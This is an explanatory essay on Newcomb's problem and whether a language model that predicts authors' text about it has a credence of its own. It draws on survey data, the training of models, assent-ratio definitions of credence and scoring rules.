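# Predicting what authors believe and having a credence of one's own

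## Newcomb's problem, divided opinion, and models that predict text

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. A person faces two boxes and may take one or both, and philosophers have disagreed for more than fifty years about which choice is rational. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous collections of text that include a good deal of this disagreement. They can argue competently for either answer, but it is much less clear whether they have an opinion about which is right, or what having one would mean.

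### Two boxes and two arguments

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem in the 1960s, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first philosophical analysis of it in 1969. A clear box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take only the opaque box or take both. Earlier, a predictor with an excellent record forecast the choice. The opaque box holds the million if the predictor expected the chooser to take only that box, and is empty if the predictor expected the chooser to take both. The chooser knows all of this except what the forecast was, and cannot now change the contents.

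*Causal vs. evidential decision theory* (Donovan, 2016) sets the predictor's accuracy at 99%, which makes the arithmetic easy. If that accuracy holds both for people who take one box and for people who take two, the payoffs are as follows.

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

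A one-boxer is someone who holds that the rational choice is to take only the opaque box. The usual argument weights each payoff by how likely it is, given that the chooser acts in a certain way:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
- Two boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

This is the method of evidential decision theory, in which an agent treats an act as evidence about the state of the world and picks the act that would be the best news. By this method, with these payoffs, taking one box has the higher expected payoff whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%, which is far below the 99% assumed here.

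A two-boxer argues that taking both boxes is rational because the money is already in the opaque box or already absent. If the probability that it is there is *p*, taking only the opaque box is worth *p* × $1,000,000 on average, and taking both is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is therefore worth $1,000 more, whatever *p* is and whatever the predictor forecast. This reasoning follows causal decision theory, in which an agent picks the act with the best expected effects and ignores anything the act merely indicates.

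So the two theories differ over which probability belongs in the sum. The evidential theorist uses the probability of the million *given* that one takes a single box, which is 0.99. The causal theorist uses the probability that the million *would be there if* one took a single box. Taking a box cannot put money into it, so this probability is the same whether one takes one box or both.

One-boxers point out that about 99 of every hundred people who take one box leave with a million dollars, while about 99 of every hundred who take two leave with a thousand. Two-boxers answer that the people who left with a thousand faced an empty opaque box, and would have left with nothing had they taken it alone. They also compare the problem to a case in which smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a taste for smoking and cancer. Smoking would then be bad news about one's health, but giving it up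 would do no good, so abstaining to avoid the bad news looks foolish. Some defenders of the evidential theory reply that the parallel fails because a person who already notices the craving learns nothing further from lighting the cigarette.

The two sides agree on more than this exchange suggests. They accept the same payoff table and the same 99% accuracy for the predictor. Most would also agree that anyone who could bind themselves to one-boxing *before* the forecast should do so, because the commitment would lead the predictor to put the money in. They disagree about the standard for judging a choice made after the forecast. Running the game with real boxes would not settle this, since both sides already expect one-boxers to leave with more money.

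### How opinion divides

Nozick remarked in 1969 that almost everyone found the answer obvious, but that people split about evenly over what it was. *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by the philosophers Bourget and Chalmers, covers the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions, including Newcomb's problem. In the *Survey Results* from PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing, 31% of respondents accepted or leaned toward one box and 39% toward two. These percentages are based on 1,071 respondents and exclude the other 714 (40%), who skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough.

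That leaves about 31% who didn't pick one side over the other, nearly as many as the one-boxers. Only about half a percent of respondents were in this group because they endorsed both answers. Respondents could also write in an alternative view or give a neutral answer, and PhilPapers lists three neutral answers: "agnostic", "too unclear to answer" and "no fact of the matter". An agnostic thinks there may well be a right answer but hasn't settled on one, whereas someone who chooses "no fact of the matter" thinks there is none.

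Specialists are much less evenly divided. Among the 48 respondents who work on decision theory, 21% favoured one box and 73% favoured two. One person's answer shifts these figures by about two points, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much. The percentages don't show whether studying decision theory turns people into two-boxers or two-boxers are more likely to study it.

A *population share*, the fraction of a group's members who hold a view, therefore depends on which group is counted. Philosophers who one-box make up 31% of those who answered the question, 19% of everyone who completed the survey, and about 44% of those who picked a side. Even those who completed the survey are a selected group, since only 23% of the philosophers invited did so.

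Published argument between 2009 and 2020 had almost no net effect on the division, though it added to the text in which each side states its case. The organisers compared their 2009 survey results with those from similar departments in 2020. Counting everyone, including people who skipped the question, one-boxers went from 21.3% to 20.1% and two-boxers from 31.4% to 31.2%.

### How a model learns to predict text

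A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how training sets those numbers. Software first cuts the training text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network takes the tokens so far and computes, for every token in the vocabulary, a probability that it comes next. The training program compares these probabilities with the token the author wrote, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the weights to make the error a little smaller. This process repeats over a body of text that often runs to trillions of words.

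The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual token. Suppose that each word is one token, and that a passage runs "The money is already there or it isn't, so the rational choice is to take", with "both" as the author's next word. If the network gave "both" a probability of 0.5, its error is about 0.69. The error would be about 0.11 at a probability of 0.9, and about 2.30 at 0.1.

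Another passage might begin "Nearly everyone who took one box got rich, so the rational choice is to take", and continue with "only". To keep its penalties low on both passages, the network has to learn which wording distinguishes one kind of argument from the other. Sometimes the wording doesn't indicate which argument the text will make, as in "In Newcomb's problem, the rational choice is to take". The average penalty is then lowest when the network's probabilities match how often such texts continue each way. The penalty depends on what authors wrote, regardless of whether they were right about the boxes.

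A model's *predictive distribution* is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible continuations of a text. The probability of a continuation of several tokens is the product of the probabilities of each token given the text before it. For example, if "both" has probability 0.6 and "boxes" then has probability 0.8, "both boxes" has probability 0.48. To generate text, a program picks a likely token, appends it to the passage, and runs the network again on the longer passage.

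A model with only this training is a *base model*. Millière and Buckner describe it as a completion engine that continues text plausibly but doesn't reliably follow instructions. Given the line "Should I take one box or two?", a base model might produce a two-boxer's answer, a one-boxer's answer, or five more questions, as on an exam paper, because any of these could follow that line in a real document.

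Chatbots come from a second stage, post-training. Developers train the base model further on examples of prompts with suitable responses, from which it learns to hold a conversation. They then adjust it using people's rankings of alternative responses, to favour answers that are helpful, honest and harmless. The *post-trained model* still computes a probability for each possible next token, but its weights no longer reflect only how existing text tends to continue. If it gives a high probability to "both" after a user's question, part of the reason may be that its trainers preferred answers of a certain kind. It also tends to reply directly, as an assistant, where the base model might have continued the exam paper, and a direct reply in the first person looks much more like an opinion.

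The argument that a language model cannot have opinions because it only predicts tokens follows a pattern that Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. They say such arguments leave out post-training, which optimises the model for things other than predicting text, and treat the goal that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. Training on prediction alone can give a network abilities that nobody set out to teach it, such as translating between languages. It can also produce internal representations that the training did not explicitly require. For example, after "The keys to the cabinet", a model should give "are" a higher probability than "is". Millière and Buckner report that erasing the information about singular and plural from a model's internal states makes it worse at such agreement, so the model was relying on a representation of grammatical number.

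Millière and Buckner also warn that a model can succeed at a task for the wrong reasons, perhaps because its training data included near-copies of the test. A fluent defence of one-boxing might come from something like a conviction, or just from having processed many such defences. We can't tell which from the training procedure alone, or from the quality of the prose.

### Credence, and a historian who has none

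A *credence* is a subject's degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.3 in rain tomorrow thinks rain is possible but less likely than not. A newspaper may print "30% chance of rain", and the forecaster may believe it, but the newspaper itself has no degree of belief about the weather. Philosophers disagree about what makes a state a credence, though most would accept this much.

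Let **R** be the proposition that one-boxing in Newcomb's problem is rational. A convinced one-boxer has a credence in R close to 1, and a convinced two-boxer close to 0. Someone who has weighed the arguments and finds them evenly balanced might have a credence of 0.5. Someone who has never heard of the problem is not at 0.5 in the same sense, and probably has no credence in R at all. Many of the 714 philosophers excluded from the survey's percentages may be in that position.

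Suppose a historian of decision theory has spent twenty years reading the literature on Newcomb's problem to study how the argument developed. Given the first half of a paper, she can write the next paragraph so well that the author would take it for their own, whichever side the author is on. She can usually tell which side that is from a few lines. She knows the survey figures, and would give a probability of 0.31 that a respondent drawn at random from the 1,071 is a one-boxer. But when asked who is right, she says she has never formed a view.

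The historian is not incoherent or even unusual. She has many credences about Newcomb's problem, such as how a paragraph will continue, which camp its author belongs to and how large the camps are, but none of them is a credence in R. The 0.31 is her degree of belief that a randomly chosen respondent is a one-boxer. To turn it into a degree of belief that one-boxing is rational, she would need a further reason to let the respondents' opinions guide her own. Her skill does not prevent her from having a view, either. A colleague might write both sides just as well and be a firm two-boxer, and a reader who saw only their imitations could not tell the two of them apart.

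A base model resembles the historian in what it can do with a half-finished paper, but it may not resemble her in anything else. She has beliefs on many subjects, and although she lacks one about R, she could easily form one. It is an open question whether any of the model's states are beliefs, either about R or about the authors whose words it predicts. If some are, it is also unclear whether any could be a credence in R, and what the model would need, beyond its skill at prediction, to be more like the colleague than the historian.

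## What a text predictor's probabilities are about

A base model's probabilities are about what an author will write next, so like the historian's 0.31, they concern people rather than the boxes. They can change a lot without any new evidence about the boxes, as a short calculation with two kinds of author shows.

### A sum over authors

Suppose that every text about Newcomb's problem comes from one of two *author types*, one-boxers and two-boxers. A model has only the text so far, its context, and has to predict the rest without knowing the author's type. The probability of a continuation is then

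P(text | context) = Σₐ P(a | context) × P(text | a, context)

where *a* stands for an author type and Σ means "add up over all the types". For each type, one takes the probability that the author belongs to it, multiplies by the probability that such an author would write this text here, and adds the results. *SoK* (2023), a survey of what language models memorise from their training data, uses a sum of this form for writing style. Each component there is the style of one author or one demographic group, and its weight is how prevalent that style is in the model's output. The formula works just as well for opinions.

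Say that a web page has got as far as "In Newcomb's problem you should", and that 40% of the people who write such pages are one-boxers. One-boxers go on to write "take one box" with probability 0.9, and two-boxers do so with probability 0.05. A one-boxer might first set out the opposing case, and a two-boxer might be describing what a friend believes, so neither figure is 0 or 1. The prediction is

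0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.36 + 0.03 = 0.39.

Now put a heading at the top of the page that suggests a forum for one-boxers. If such a heading is 8.5 times as common above a one-boxer's text as above a two-boxer's, then Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, multiplies the odds by 8.5. They go from 40:60 to 340:60, which makes the author a one-boxer with probability 85%. If authors of each type still write as before, the prediction becomes

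0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.765 + 0.0075 ≈ 0.77.

The probability of "take one box" has nearly doubled only because the heading indicates where the page came from. The heading offers no argument for taking one box. A reader with a credence of 0.2 in R should now expect a different sentence, but the heading gives her no reason to change that credence.

A credence in R can also change while the predictions stay the same. Suppose an argument changes the mind of the historian's colleague, the firm two-boxer, and his credence in R goes from near 0 to near 1. He should still expect a handout from a two-boxers' seminar to recommend taking both boxes. His predictions should change only if he thinks the argument will convince other authors too.

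The author's own words are also evidence about the author's type. If the page without the heading continues with "take one box", the probability that a one-boxer wrote it is 0.36 ÷ 0.39, or about 92%, so the prediction for the next sentence depends mostly on how one-boxers write. *SoK* reports that, under some technical conditions, a long enough prompt can make a model behave like any single component of the mixture.

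A network might produce the probabilities in the formula without keeping anything like a list of author types. Still, training on long texts favours a network with something that serves the same purpose. Imagine that all authors were waverers, each of whom wrote "take one box" 39% of the time, independently on each occasion. The prediction for a single answer would be 0.39, the same as for the divided population. But suppose a page contains two answers by the same author, and that the answers are independent once the author's type is fixed. In the divided population, the probability that both answers are "take one box" is 0.40 × 0.9² + 0.60 × 0.05², or about 0.33. Among waverers it is 0.39², or about 0.15. If real authors fall into camps, a model that treated them as waverers would make avoidable errors on every page with more than one answer.

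### Four numbers that can come apart

The example contains three different numbers, and a credence in R would be a fourth.

| Quantity | What it is about | Value in the example | What should change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token probability | The next words of this text | 0.39, then 0.77 with the heading | Anything in the context that bears on the wording |
| Probability of an author type | Who wrote this text | 40% one-boxer, then 85% | Evidence about the author |
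| Population share | The people who write such pages | 40% one-boxers | Authors changing their minds, or a different choice of group |
| Credence in R | Whether one-boxing is rational | None given | Reasons for or against one-boxing |

The table treats "take one box" as if it were a single token. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) also distinguishes between the probability of one token, the probability of a complete phrase, and the number a model prints when asked for a probability. A model might print "70%" when asked about R while its probability for the phrase "take one box" is 0.39. These are consistent because the printed number is text with its own probability.

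The population share is a fact about people, and it would be 40% even if nobody had built a language model. It's also easy to get wrong from text, because people who write more pages have more influence on training. In the 2020 survey, one-boxers were 44% of the philosophers who picked a side. If each of them wrote twice as many pages as each two-boxer, they would produce about 61% of the group's pages. A model could match those pages perfectly and still give a very poor estimate of how philosophers divide.

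Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, list several reasons text is a biased sample of what people think. Writers tend to mention what is unusual and leave out what is obvious. For example, language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom write that a banana is yellow. Dominant groups also write more than their share. Unlike a collection of web pages, a good survey corrects for these biases through the choice of whom to ask and how to weight their answers.

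Even a correct estimate of the share of people who believe a proposition is not a credence in that proposition. Wagner and Abend illustrate this with a 2022 survey of American adults, in which roughly 80% thought the Earth was round, 10% thought it was flat, and 10% weren't sure. A system that answered in those proportions would confidently tell one user in ten that the Earth is flat. Its answers would match the population, but anyone with access to the scientific evidence should have a credence in a flat Earth far below 0.1. Wagner and Abend find the same confusion in research on data labelling, where some work counts a model as well calibrated if its probabilities match the proportions of human annotators who chose each label. That measures how well the model predicts annotators, who may be wrong.

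The gap between the share and a sensible credence is obvious with the Earth because the evidence is overwhelming. It is easier to overlook with R. A credence of 0.4 in R and a forecast that 40% of authors are one-boxers would both be reasonable, so the same number could be read as either.

The probability of an author type is the best candidate for a credence among the numbers a predictor needs. It concerns a matter of fact (who wrote the page), it should respond to evidence as Bayes's rule prescribes, and it affects many later predictions at once. The historian certainly has credences of this sort, and perhaps a model does too. But a credence of 0.85 that the author is a one-boxer is a belief about the author, and someone could hold it along with a credence of 0.05 or 0.95 in R, or with no credence in R at all.

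### Reading a credence off the word "yes"

If a model's probabilities concern what people write, one might try to get at R by asking about it directly and looking at the probability of "yes". In *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024, revised November 2025), Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues develop this idea into a definition of credence for language models. They concede that a model assigns its probabilities to tokens, which are smaller than propositions, and that each is a probability that the token will appear in a text. They therefore put the proposition *p* inside a question, "Is it the case that *p*?", and start from the probability that the next token is "yes".

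This first attempt gives too low a number for two reasons. A model may agree in other words, such as "yeah", "indeed" or "I couldn't agree more". So Hofweber and colleagues add up the probabilities of all such *assent sequences*, and call the total as(*p*). A model may also avoid the question, perhaps by saying that an AI cannot address such issues. They therefore add up the ways of disagreeing as well, call that total ds(*p*), and ignore everything else:

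cr(*p*) = as(*p*) ÷ (as(*p*) + ds(*p*)).

On this proposal, the model's credence in *p* is the probability that it assents, given that it either assents or dissents. In practice, one can often count only "yes" and "no" answers.

Hofweber and colleagues leave answers like "I am quite sure that *p*" out of both totals because they want to be able to ask whether a model's expressions of confidence match its credence. That question would be circular if those expressions helped determine the credence. The definition also doesn't guarantee coherence. A model's credences in *p* and in not-*p* might add up to more than 1, and Hofweber and colleagues would treat this as a failure of rationality in the model, not a flaw in the definition.

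Suppose a base model is asked whether one-boxing is rational (R), and it predicts answers from the two author types. One-boxers assent with probability 0.90 and dissent with probability 0.05, two-boxers do the reverse, and the remaining 0.05 in each case goes to other replies. With 40% one-boxers, as(R) is 0.36 + 0.03 = 0.39 and ds(R) is 0.02 + 0.54 = 0.56. The model's credence in R would be 0.39 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.41. With the forum heading above the question, it would be 0.7725 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.81. By this measure, a heading that contains no argument roughly doubles the model's credence that one-boxing is rational.

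The survey figures give a similar result. For a model that exactly reproduced the answers in the 2020 survey, the formula gives 0.31 ÷ (0.31 + 0.39), which is just the relabeled share of one-boxers among respondents who picked a side. The formula also excludes everyone who picked neither, although a person who usually picked neither would seem to have no settled view of R.

Hofweber and colleagues can fairly reply that their definition uses only the bare question, which rules out the forum heading. A neutral prompt does keep the probability from shifting, but the probability is still about what the sort of people who answer such questions would say, because that is what a base model has to predict. The 0.41 came from a prompt with no heading. It's also doubtful that any prompt is neutral between kinds of author. "Is it the case that" sounds more like a philosophy seminar than a conversation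 among friends, and specialists in decision theory favour two boxes far more often than other philosophers do.

A stronger reply is to apply the definition only to post-trained models. Hofweber and colleagues hold that a pure text predictor generally has no beliefs, because its internal states don't aim at truth, but that a model trained to be truthful may well have some. When such a model answers "yes", the probability of that word is no longer a forecast of what a stranger on the web would write. So the mixture formula with its two author types doesn't describe where the probability came from, and the objection from the forum heading is much weaker.

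But post-training also distorts a model's probabilities. A guesser who has a credence of 0.6 in "yes" on each question, and who earns one point per correct answer, can expect 0.6 points per question if she always says "yes". If she matches her credence by saying "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time, she can expect only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. So she does best to say "yes" every time, and an observer who took the frequency of "yes" for her credence would put it at 1.

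Wagner and Abend argue that this happens to models trained to give good responses. Rewards go to individual answers, so the best policy is to put all the probability on the answer with the highest expected reward. In practice trainers also penalise a model for moving too far from the base model, which keeps some probability on the alternatives. Researchers have often found that a post-trained model's probability for its answer is higher than the rate at which such answers are correct, and have called this overconfidence. Wagner and Abend say these researchers make a category error, because the probability of giving an answer was never supposed to equal the probability that the answer is right.

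They illustrate the difference with grammatical number. After the words "The keys to the cabinet", a model's probability for "are" should match how often writers continue that way. If someone instead asks the model which word is most likely to follow, it should answer "are" with probability close to 1, as long as "are" is the most common continuation. Similarly, a post-trained model might give "yes" a probability of 0.97 when asked about R, even if whatever estimate lies behind the answer is only slightly above 0.5.

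A further complication applies to R in particular. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that human feedback may connect a model to what the raters believe, and not directly to the truth. This hardly matters for a question like the capital of France. But raters would presumably disagree about Newcomb's problem as other people do, so a divided population, this time of raters, could again shape the answer.

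Wagner and Abend advise having the model state a probability outright, as a weather forecaster does. They admit that such statements are often poorly calibrated, though better than estimates from token probabilities. The advice doesn't help with R for a base model, since its "70%" is only a prediction of the figure an author would give. With a post-trained model, following the advice at least means asking the right question. But nobody can check the reply against outcomes, as they can for a forecaster who says "70%" on a hundred different days.

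The assent ratio therefore works better as a gauge of credence than as a definition of it. Hofweber and colleagues say that it corresponds to strength of belief, assuming the model can be said to have beliefs at all, and they restrict it to what a model reveals in its answers, which excludes a model that lies. If we have independent reason to think that a model's "yes" expresses a belief in R, the ratio may indicate roughly how firm that belief is. The ratio can't supply that reason, because a base model with no view of its own would also have an assent ratio when imitating a divided public.

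### Philosophers who predict their colleagues

People often have both a view about the boxes and an estimate of how many others share it, and a survey can collect the two separately. In 2009, alongside their first survey of philosophers' opinions, Bourget and Chalmers ran a "Metasurvey" in which philosophers predicted the survey's results (*What Do Philosophers Believe?*, 2013). Both surveys targeted the regular faculty of 99 leading departments, 216 of whom took part in the Metasurvey. For each question, they estimated what percentage of respondents would favour each view and what percentage would give some other answer or skip it.

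The predictors consistently expected far too few "other" answers. On Newcomb's problem, 47.4% of answers were "other", about half of them from people who said they didn't know the issue well enough. Bourget and Chalmers suspected that these errors had more to do with how people fill in surveys than with philosophy, so they dropped the category and rescaled the rest to total 100%. After this adjustment, 59.6% of the remaining respondents favoured two boxes, and the mean prediction was 60.0%.

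Individual philosophers were much less accurate than this suggests, with an average error of 15.7 percentage points on the question. Two people who predicted 44% and 76% would each be about 16 points off, but their average would be almost exactly right. Errors didn't always cancel. On average, the philosophers expected an even split on whether there is a real distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, but about 71% of those who took a side accepted the distinction.

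A one-boxer who predicted that 60% of her colleagues would take two boxes was not contradicting herself, and she could have revised either opinion without changing the other. Over all the questions, the predictors on average underestimated support for their own views by about 2.5 points and overestimated support for opposing views by about 1.4 points, so they weren't simply inflating their own side.

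A person's beliefs about what others think can also keep her from writing what she thinks herself. Bourget and Chalmers imagine a philosopher who accepts the distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, and who thinks that appealing to it would strengthen her article. She leaves it out because she wrongly believes that most of her colleagues reject it, so her article shows less support for the distinction than she has. A model trained on such articles learns what people write with their readers in mind, so even a perfect account of how each author type writes would not directly record what each type believes.

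*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) followed the model of the 2009 surveys. It asked researchers in natural language processing, the field that produced language models, what they believed and what they predicted their colleagues believed. It looked especially for controversies where researchers might be wrong about their colleagues' views.

### One's own view as evidence about others

A person's opinion is separate from her estimate of other people's opinions, but the two are seldom independent. In 1977 the psychologists Ross, Greene and House reported in *The “False Consensus Effect”* that people who make a choice tend to think it is more common than people who choose differently do. In one experiment they asked 40 Stanford students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that said "Repent". The 20 who agreed estimated on average that 63.5% of their peers would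 agree, while the 20 who refused estimated 23.3%.

Ross and colleagues stress that the effect is relative: it is a difference between two groups' estimates of the same thing. A tightrope walker who knows that few people walk tightropes still shows the effect if he thinks the practice is a little less rare than other people do. This is why the Metasurvey's averages don't rule the effect out. Suppose that 70% of philosophers hold some view, that its supporters guess 52%, and that its opponents guess 48%. Each side estimates more support for its own position than the other side does. But the supporters underestimate their own share by 18 points, while the opponents overestimate theirs by 22. Because there are many more supporters, philosophers on average underestimate the share who agree with them by 6 points. Majorities that nearly everyone underestimated were common in the Metasurvey, so something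 similar may explain its result.

The psychologist Robyn Dawes pointed out in 1989 that a "false consensus" need not be false. A philosopher who has seen no surveys might think that one-boxers make up either 30% or 60% of the profession, with equal probability. If she ignored her own view, she would expect 45%. But she is also a member of the profession and can treat herself as a random draw from it.

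- If she is a one-boxer, the probability of the 60% hypothesis rises to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.3), or two thirds, and she should expect 50% one-boxers.
- If she is a two-boxer, it falls to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.7), or about 0.36, and she should expect about 41%.

So two philosophers who reason flawlessly from the same starting point end up nine points apart. The calculation uses the fact that she is a one-boxer but doesn't use whether one-boxing is rational, so it treats her view of R as data about a member of the profession.

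People seem to lean on this evidence too much. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, asked 122 students whether they agreed with each of 40 statements from a personality test, and later what percentage of the population would agree. For every statement, students who agreed gave a higher average estimate than those who didn't. Dawes's argument justifies part of that difference. But students also tended to overestimate agreement, relative to the true percentages, more for statements they had endorsed, which sound reasoning from a sample of one would not explain. The tendency persisted when Krueger and Clement explained the bias beforehand, and also when they showed the correct figure after each estimate. In another experiment, it persisted even when students knew the answers of 20 randomly chosen people who all agreed with one another.

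McCoy and Prelec (2017), in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, treat a person's own answer and their prediction of others' answers as connected but distinct. Each person receives a private signal, which represents whatever information or experience they have that bears on the question. The signal affects both how the person votes and how they expect others to vote. The vote and the prediction correlate because both depend on the signal, not because the vote influences the prediction.

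Such a correlation is therefore weak evidence that a system has an opinion. Choi, Hong and Kim (2024), in *People will agree what I think*, found that chatbots of early 2024 tended to estimate more agreement with an option when experimenters told them in the prompt that they had chosen it. The experimenters made the choice, so the higher estimates didn't reveal a preference the models already had.

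### Scoring an answer and a prediction

*On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys* explains that Bourget and Chalmers considered a prize for the most accurate predictor in the Metasurvey, but decided against it so as not to encourage guessing by people who had no idea. Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum*, a scoring method for surveys, does reward good predictions, and it rewards answers by a separate rule. Each respondent picks an answer and predicts what share of respondents will pick each one. *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (Carvalho and Larson, 2011) gives a compact account of how the scores work.

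The answer's *information score* is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its actual share of respondents to the average share they predicted for it. (The average is a geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of *n* numbers.) An answer scores well if it is more common than people expected. If 50% of respondents chose it and the average prediction was 25%, it scores ln 2, or about 0.69. If the average prediction was 75% instead, it scores about −0.41.

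The prediction gets a *prediction score*, which measures how far it falls from the actual shares. For each answer, one multiplies the actual share by the logarithm of the ratio of predicted to actual share, then adds the results. If 40% of respondents are one-boxers and 60% are two-boxers, a prediction of 40:60 scores 0, the maximum. A prediction of 50:50 scores about −0.02, and one of 20:80 about −0.10. A one-boxer and a two-boxer who make the same prediction get the same prediction score.

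Rewarding surprisingly common answers can make people honest because one's own view is evidence about others' views. In the earlier example, a one-boxer expected 50% one-boxers, while a two-boxer expected 41%. The one-boxer therefore thinks some of her colleagues underestimate how common her answer is, and she expects it to be more common than predicted. If everyone else reasons as she does and answers honestly, her expected information score is about 0.05 for "one box" and −0.12 for "two boxes". A two-boxer's expected scores are about −0.14 for "one box" and 0.03 for "two boxes", so each does best by telling the truth. Prelec proved that honesty is in general the best policy when others are honest, provided that the population is large and that respondents start from the same probabilities and update them by Bayes's rule.

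The method elicits the truth about what respondents think. In the example, a sincere one-boxer and a sincere two-boxer both gain by reporting their opinions, although at most one of them can be right about the boxes. The method also assumes that each respondent already has an opinion, because it gives people a reason to report an opinion but does not help them form one.

The prediction score closely resembles the penalty that trains a base model. Both use logarithms, and both are best when the stated probabilities match the actual frequencies. Training on text has no counterpart to the information score, because the model never submits an answer in addition to its prediction. The historian could complete the prediction half of Prelec's form, earn a perfect score on it, and leave the other half blank. If someone asks a base model to fill in the blank half, it makes another prediction, this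 time of what a person completing the form would put there.

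## What makes a state a credence, and whether a predictor's states qualify

A base model can predict what people would write in the blank half of Prelec's form. Whether it also has a credence of its own to enter there depends on what a credence is. Philosophers have tied credences to betting, to the interpretation that makes best sense of someone's behaviour, to the role a state plays in a mind, and to representations in the head. For a belief about rain, these accounts usually agree. Someone who is 70% confident of rain bets and packs accordingly, and something in her brain explains both. The accounts are harder to apply to R, and harder still when the possible believer is a language model.

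### Bets that nobody can settle

The philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926 to measure a belief by how a person acts on it. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who would pay up to 70 cents for the ticket, but no more, has a credence of about 0.7 in rain. The statistician Leonard Savage later proved a more general result, which Keeling and Street (2024) explain in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*. If a person's preferences among acts are consistent in certain ways, she chooses as if she were maximising expected value, and only one set of credences fits her choices. One requirement is that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. Many economists treat the credences that fit her choices as a summary of those choices and make no claim about her mental life.

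A ticket that pays $1 if one-boxing is rational will never pay, because no event will show whether it is. Convinced one-boxers and convinced two-boxers who understand this should all offer nothing for the ticket. If a panel of decision theorists settled it by majority vote, its price would depend on how the panel seemed likely to vote. The historian, who knows that nearly three quarters of specialists favour two boxes, could trade tickets settled this way profitably and still have no credence in R.

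A choice between the boxes is a better substitute, because it is the act that R is about. One choice reveals little, but an experimenter can vary the payoffs. Let the clear box hold *s* dollars instead of $1,000, and keep the predictor's accuracy at 99%. By evidential reasoning, one box is worth $990,000 and two are worth *s* + $10,000, so one box is better by $980,000 − *s*. By causal reasoning, two boxes are better by *s*. Now take someone who is unsure which reasoning is right. She has a credence of *r* in the evidential kind, and she weighs each side's advice by her credence in it and by the money at stake. She takes one box if

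*r* × (980,000 − *s*) > (1 − *r*) × *s*,

which simplifies to *s* < 980,000 × *r*. The amount at which she starts taking both boxes therefore reveals her credence. If she switches at $490,000, her credence is 0.5, and if she switches at $98,000, it is 0.1. With the usual $1,000 in the clear box, she takes one box as long as her credence is above about 0.001. The standard version of the problem would thus be a very poor test of what such a person believes.

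The measurement assumes that R is true if and only if evidential reasoning is correct, and that a dollar at stake counts equally under both theories. It also assumes that she hedges by weighing both theories according to how likely she finds them. Many two-boxers would instead follow whichever theory they find more likely, so their choices would show only whether their credence in R was above or below 0.5.

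A base model makes no choice of its own here, but it can continue a first-person story that stops at "I decided to take". Suppose that 40% of the people who write such stories are committed one-boxers and the rest are committed two-boxers. If we ignore slips, the model should give one-boxing a probability of 0.4 whether the clear box holds $1,000 or $900,000. A single hedger with a credence of 0.4 would instead always take one box when the clear box held less than $392,000, and always take both when it held more. Varying the payoffs can therefore distinguish a forecast about a divided population from one chooser's uncertainty. It can't establish whose uncertainty it is, because a base model could also write a convincing story about a hedger.

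### One interpretation for many answers

Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if they best explain all its behaviour, not only its bets, whatever is going on inside it. On this view, a subject would have a credence of 0.4 in R if that number, together with the subject's goals, best explained its advice, arguments, choices and hesitations about Newcomb's problem.

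Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, based an experiment on this idea. They gave nine language models up to 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and predicting which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. For each case, a model answered 16 questions. Three asked in different ways how likely something was, and 13 asked for a decision. Some decisions were bets. For example, a bet that wins four points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't is worth taking when the probability is above 20%. Other questions gave the same threshold directly, or implied it by penalizing a missed case four times as heavily as a false alarm.

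Smolin and Wilder then assumed that all 16 answers depended on a single hidden number between 0 and 1, and that a higher number always made a "yes" decision more likely. This worked well for the most capable models. When the researchers estimated the number from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others, they put pairs of cases in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time. Adding a second hidden number didn't noticeably improve the predictions. Weaker models were less consistent, and often accepted a decision presented as a bet only at a higher level of confidence.

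The hidden number comes from a model's answers and not from the facts, so one could try the same method with R. One could ask a model for the probability of R, for advice to a friend who faces the boxes, and for its own choice at various payoffs. A single number might predict all these answers, but it could be the model's estimate of how many people favour one box. In the three areas Smolin and Wilder studied, each question had a fact that settled it, and the case description contained evidence about that fact. With R, one would have to check that the number changes with arguments about the boxes and not just with opinion.

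A base model is a much worse candidate for having a credence than the instruction-following models in this experiment, because its advice on the boxes changes with the forum heading. The hypothesis that it predicts authors makes better sense of its output as a whole than the hypothesis that it believes R to degree 0.4, because only the first explains why the advice changes.

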